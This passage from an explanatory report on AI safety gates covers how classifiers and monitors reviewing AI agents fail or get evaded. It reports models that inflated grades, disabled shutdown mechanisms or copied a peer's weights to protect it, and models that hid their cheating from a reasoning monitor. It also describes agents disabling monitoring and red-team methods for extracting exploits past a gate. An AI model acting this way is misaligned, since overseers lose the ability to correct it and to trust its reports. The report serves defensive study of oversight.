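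The result is the change in misses, not the miss rate, and the published figures on fallbacks leave this change out. The five newly missed requests matter even though the total improved. If all five involve the same kind of attack, the update has opened a gap that attackers could use repeatedly. The compatibility score for model updates is based on the same reasoning. Apollo Research's test of Claude Code's auto mode, described earlier, reported its results in this form.

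#### Attacking the new gate

Ordinary traffic contains few determined attackers, so developers also need to simulate them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a language model without safety training tries to complete a cyberattack in an isolated environment with the help of the guarded model. The attacking model can make up to 400 calls, sees when the gate blocks it, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. An automatic check confirms whether the attack worked.

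Anthropic had removed two tasks from this test and added seven since its previous release, so it reran the test on three earlier models, with eight runs per model. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Together with the replay, this suggests that the September changes reduced false alarms without making the system much easier to attack, although the test can't separate the effects of the new gate from those of the new model.

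Outside testers looked for attacks that Anthropic's own tests might miss. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers got one by also using a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1's contributions looked harmless on their own. A gate that checks only the requests to one model can't easily prevent this, and a stricter threshold would mainly stop more legitimate work. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another testing company, got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

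After the events of June, Anthropic also promised to give US government partners early access to both its models and its safeguards, and to share the safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks. An evaluator who tests only the unguarded model would learn nothing about an update like the one in July.

#### Testing the gate, model and fallback together

Testing the components separately can't show how a conversation continues after a switch. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic therefore repeated part of its behavioural audit with all the classifiers and fallbacks turned on. In this audit, other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Each model went through about 720 investigations. Flagged cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8, while flagged requests about biology or AI research went to Opus 5.

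The fallbacks made the system's behaviour slightly worse on several measures. The system sometimes switched from Fable 5.1 to a model that tended to behave less well, which then continued the conversation. Anthropic points out that the fallback is less able to help with anything dangerous, and the scores for harmful behaviour were low. But testing only Fable 5.1 or the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The result applies only to these fallbacks, so a developer who replaces one would need to run the audit again.

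## Can the gate and the model come to collude?

A gate and its model can fail together in three ways. They may share a blind spot and make the same mistake. Training or selection may favour models whose harmful actions happen to pass the gate. Or the gate may recognise the harm and let it through to protect the model, which is collusion in the ordinary sense. Researchers have measured shared blind spots many times and have trained models that learned to pass a gate, but they have seen deliberate cooperation only in staged tests.

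### Shared blind spots

Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in 1% of cases, and its gate misses 10% of the harmful mistakes in a standard test. If the gate's misses are unrelated to the kinds of mistake this model makes, it also misses about 10% of the model's harmful mistakes, and harm passes in 1% × 10% = 0.1% of cases. If the gate misses exactly the kinds of mistake this model makes, harm passes in up to 1% of cases, the same as with no gate. The amount of harm that passes depends on the gate's miss rate on this model's own mistakes, which the test doesn't measure if its mistakes came from somewhere else.

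Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even unrelated ones. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A gate from another company may therefore be less independent of the model than it appears.

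Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because unrelated models will choose the same wrong option if it is especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by checking how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question. A shared mistake gets past the gate whatever its cause, but if the case is misleading, replacing the gate with one from another developer won't help much.

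Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often the models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, if two independent models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, they agree on 81% by both being right and on another 0.3% by picking the same wrong option. If the real models agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. (The published version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.)

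Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, gates built on more capable models will catch more mistakes overall, but a growing share of the mistakes they miss will be ones they would make themselves.

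Studies from 2026 also found large overlaps in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and estimated that together they were worth fewer than three independent voters. Their errors had a correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families.

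Shared blind spots also reduce the benefit of adding more gates. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a case where half of a model's answers are wrong, and each gate stops on average 70% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. The table shows the share of wrong answers among those that pass every gate.

| Gates | If the gates err independently | If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 |
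|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Out of 500 wrong answers, the first gate lets 150 through. An independent second gate would stop 70% of those and leave 45. But the 150 that got past the first gate are mostly ones that are hard for gates to catch, so a correlated second gate stops only about half and leaves 77. With five gates, a developer who assumes independence underestimates the failure rate by a factor of 20. Han assumed the correlation of 0.3, so the table shows how the problem grows but doesn't measure its size in any product. If some mistakes get past every gate of a given kind, adding more of those gates won't stop them.

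A developer can measure how correlated two gates' errors are by running both gates on the same known mistakes. If each gate misses 100 out of 1,000 and their errors are independent, about 10 mistakes will get past both. If 60 get past both, the second gate stops only 40 of the 100 mistakes that the first one missed.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

Some developers ask a model to review its own actions because this needs no second system. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one experiment, a model rating code changes in a new conversation separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response, mainly because it gave faulty code higher scores. In another experiment, reviewing its own earlier work made a model five times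 as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions.

Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the code was on the model's own side of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written it. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on another model's code could therefore get an AUROC of 0.99 and wrongly expect the same in use. Moving the review to a new conversation removes most of the bias. Approval classifiers that run as separate calls already work this way.

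A new conversation doesn't remove a shared blind spot, though. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images, each time in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The researchers also had every model check wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had written it. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would then accept 70% to 90% of its own.

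The models apparently misread the image the same way twice. When asked the question again without seeing the earlier answer, they made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. These were fairly small open models, and medical images are unusually hard for them, so the percentages are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary text or code. But the result explains why hiding the author's name may not be enough.

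Findings from other studies differ on whether models prefer their own work when they don't know whose it is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked their own higher than other judges did, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. But those judges rated selections on a task with no correct answer, so a familiar writing style or a shared mistake had little chance to affect the ratings. The two findings are consistent if most of the preference comes from the content of the answer. Labels can also matter, since judges in the second study gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, whoever had produced it.

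*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that some apparent self-preference is poor judgment on hard questions. It recommends measuring how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from an equally capable model. Self-preference and poor judgment would both lead a gate to let mistakes through, but switching to an equally capable gate from another source would reduce only self-preference.

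### When a model learns to pass its gate

Freezing the model prevents the most direct form of collusion. Its weights don't change when the gate blocks an action, so it can't gradually learn from thousands of blocks which harmful actions get through. Three indirect routes to collusion remain.

First, the agent could adapt to the reviewer within a session. The feedback that helps an agent find a safe alternative after a refusal could also lead it to a harmful action that the reviewer doesn't recognise. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer. The agent loses what it learns this way when the session ends, unless the system saves it in notes or a memory file.

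Developers can also select for harmful actions that get past the gate when they choose between versions of a model. Suppose versions A and B each attempt 100 harmful actions in a test, and the gate blocks 90 of A's and 50 of B's. A developer who prefers the version with fewer blocks will choose B, although five times as many of its harmful actions get through. This can happen even if neither version learned anything from the gate.

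The remaining route to collusion is training the next model on sessions that the gate allowed. With the earlier figures of 1% and 10%, filtering would cut the share of harmful examples in the training data from 1% to about 0.1%. The remaining harmful examples would all be ones the gate had missed, so the next model might learn precisely the harmful behavior that the gate misses.

The pressure on a model to learn to get past the gate is strongest when the gate's score is part of the model's training. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model monitor the written reasoning of another that was learning to solve coding tasks. The monitor was good at spotting plans to cheat on the tests. When the researchers also penalised the coding model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, cheating fell at first. With enough training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing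 it in its reasoning, so the monitor raised fewer alarms.

Critics such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz conclude that developers should never train a model against the tools they use to inspect it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) argues that this rule is too broad. The researchers took two models that readily answered harmful requests and trained them to lower their scores on a harmfulness probe. When the probe stayed fixed, the models fully met the training target, but their harmfulness remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept refitting the probe as the models changed, harmfulness fell substantially.

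They also trained a third model, Qwen3-14B, against probes for dishonesty. With refitted probes, its score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes trained afterwards could still detect harmfulness, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and dishonesty, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training.

The improvement had side effects. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright. Asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others sometimes produced broken text. The evidence is also limited, because the largest model had about 14 billion parameters and the new probes were tested on examples like those they were trained on. Still, the study is good evidence that training against a probe needn't destroy the information an auditor needs, and even better evidence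 that a fixed gate is a poor training target, because the old probe's scores no longer showed how the model behaved. The stale probes described earlier also lost accuracy, but in their case nobody had trained the model to lower their scores.

### Tests of deliberate cooperation

To cooperate deliberately with the model, a gate would have to work out whose action it is reviewing and what would happen if it refused. A general-purpose language model used as an approval classifier might be able to do this, but a small probe that turns activations into a single score can't.

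*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models protect each other from being shut down. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a model at a fictional company had to grade another agent's work or manage the server that held that agent's weights. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Documents given to the model described how the two had got on in the past, but nobody asked it to protect the other agent.

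All eight models sometimes did so anyway. They raised failing grades above the shutdown threshold, turned off the shutdown mechanism or copied the other agent's weights to another server. Some of these behaviours occurred in up to 99% of runs, and they were more common when the other agent had been cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused to carry out the task instead. The inflated grades are most relevant here because grading another agent's work resembles what a gate does.

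*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same tendency in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When it replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested protected the human about as often as the AI agent, so loyalty between AI systems is an unlikely explanation. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. Possible causes given in the paper include role-playing and safety training that has made models too reluctant to harm others.

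In these tests, the reviewing model knew the other agent's history and the consequences of a bad grade, whereas a real approval classifier usually receives the user's request and a proposed command. The results show that capable models may misreport what they find when they know that honesty will harm someone. They don't show that approval classifiers do this, but they are a good reason not to tell a gate what will happen to the agent it reviews.

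Evidence about whether models protect copies of themselves is weaker. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts after being told Claude had written them. The label raised the scores given by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. The test measures only the effect of the label, so a model could pass it and still overlook mistakes it would make itself.

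Khullar and colleagues point out that a model that judges its own work leniently can produce the same results as one that colludes, without any hidden aim. A gate's approval of a copy's harmful action therefore doesn't prove that the two cooperated, and they could still fail together even if neither were scheming. One way to tell the difference is to present the same action with and without information about its author and the consequences. If the gate has a blind spot, its verdict should stay the same, whereas if it is deliberately protecting the copy, its verdict should depend on that information.

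Nothing like the staged tests has clearly happened in real use. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice, though it tests each model for this. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents disabled monitoring during routine coding tasks, but disabling a monitor is not cooperating with it. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* recounts that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents set up a message board and took unauthorised actions to help each other. That cooperation was among agents doing the work, not between an agent and its gate.

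### Weighing the remedies

Using a gate from a different model family helps with shared blind spots, but the correlations in *Hidden Clones* fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 between families. A strong objection is that an unrelated gate may be less capable, and may miss more than a capable gate that shares the model's blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

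An invented example shows when each type of gate is better. A model makes 1,000 harmful mistakes. A capable gate from the model's own family misses every mistake in the blind spot it shares with the model and 5% of the rest. A weaker, unrelated gate misses 30% of mistakes both inside and outside that blind spot.

| Share of mistakes in the blind spot | Capable related gate misses | Weaker unrelated gate misses | Both together miss |
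|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 300 | 44 |
| 26% | 297 | 300 | 89 |
| 50% | 525 | 300 | 158 |

The related gate is better as long as the blind spot covers less than about 26% of the mistakes. Using both gates is safest, but it costs more to run and adds the second gate's false alarms to the first's. The last column is also optimistic, because no two real gates are fully independent. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own models to review their coding agents. Neither company's account of its design compares this with using another developer's model as the gate, so it's unclear which row of the table applies to them.

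Giving the gate different evidence may help more than switching it to a different model family. Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested a method that uses no second model, and the share of wrong answers it accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best alternative they tried. The method turns the answer into one specific question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. The model then examines the image for that detail without being told which answer it supports. In coding, a gate can similarly use a report of what a command did in an isolated copy of the workspace. A weaker gate can also do well if it has good evidence. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o as a monitor, and although it was less capable than the reasoning model it monitored, it could read that model's reasoning.

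Claude Code's auto mode hides the agent's arguments from the gate, which protects against persuasion and gives the gate less information about whose action it is reviewing. But if the agent and the gate share a blind spot, a command that falls in it looks just as harmless to the gate without the explanation. Anthropic regards blocking actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Blocking can catch an agent that hides a bad intention but takes an obviously harmful action, while monitoring can catch one whose action looks harmless but whose reasoning does not. The two checks can run separately, so that the gate never reads the reasoning.

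Limits on retries matter because a gate's small miss rate adds up over many attempts. If a gate misses a harmful action 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty. The increase is smaller if the gate tends to give the same verdict each time. A strict limit also stops some agents that would have found a safe alternative, so it makes most sense for irreversible actions.

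Even with these measures, a developer needs fresh test cases to check whether the gate still works on the current model. The cases should come from the model's recent mistakes, produced in the same way as in real use. The developer should keep some of them out of both training and the choice between versions, because a test used to choose which version to release becomes another target to optimize for. The labels have to come from people or from observed results. If the gate supplies them, every mistake it misses will be labeled harmless.
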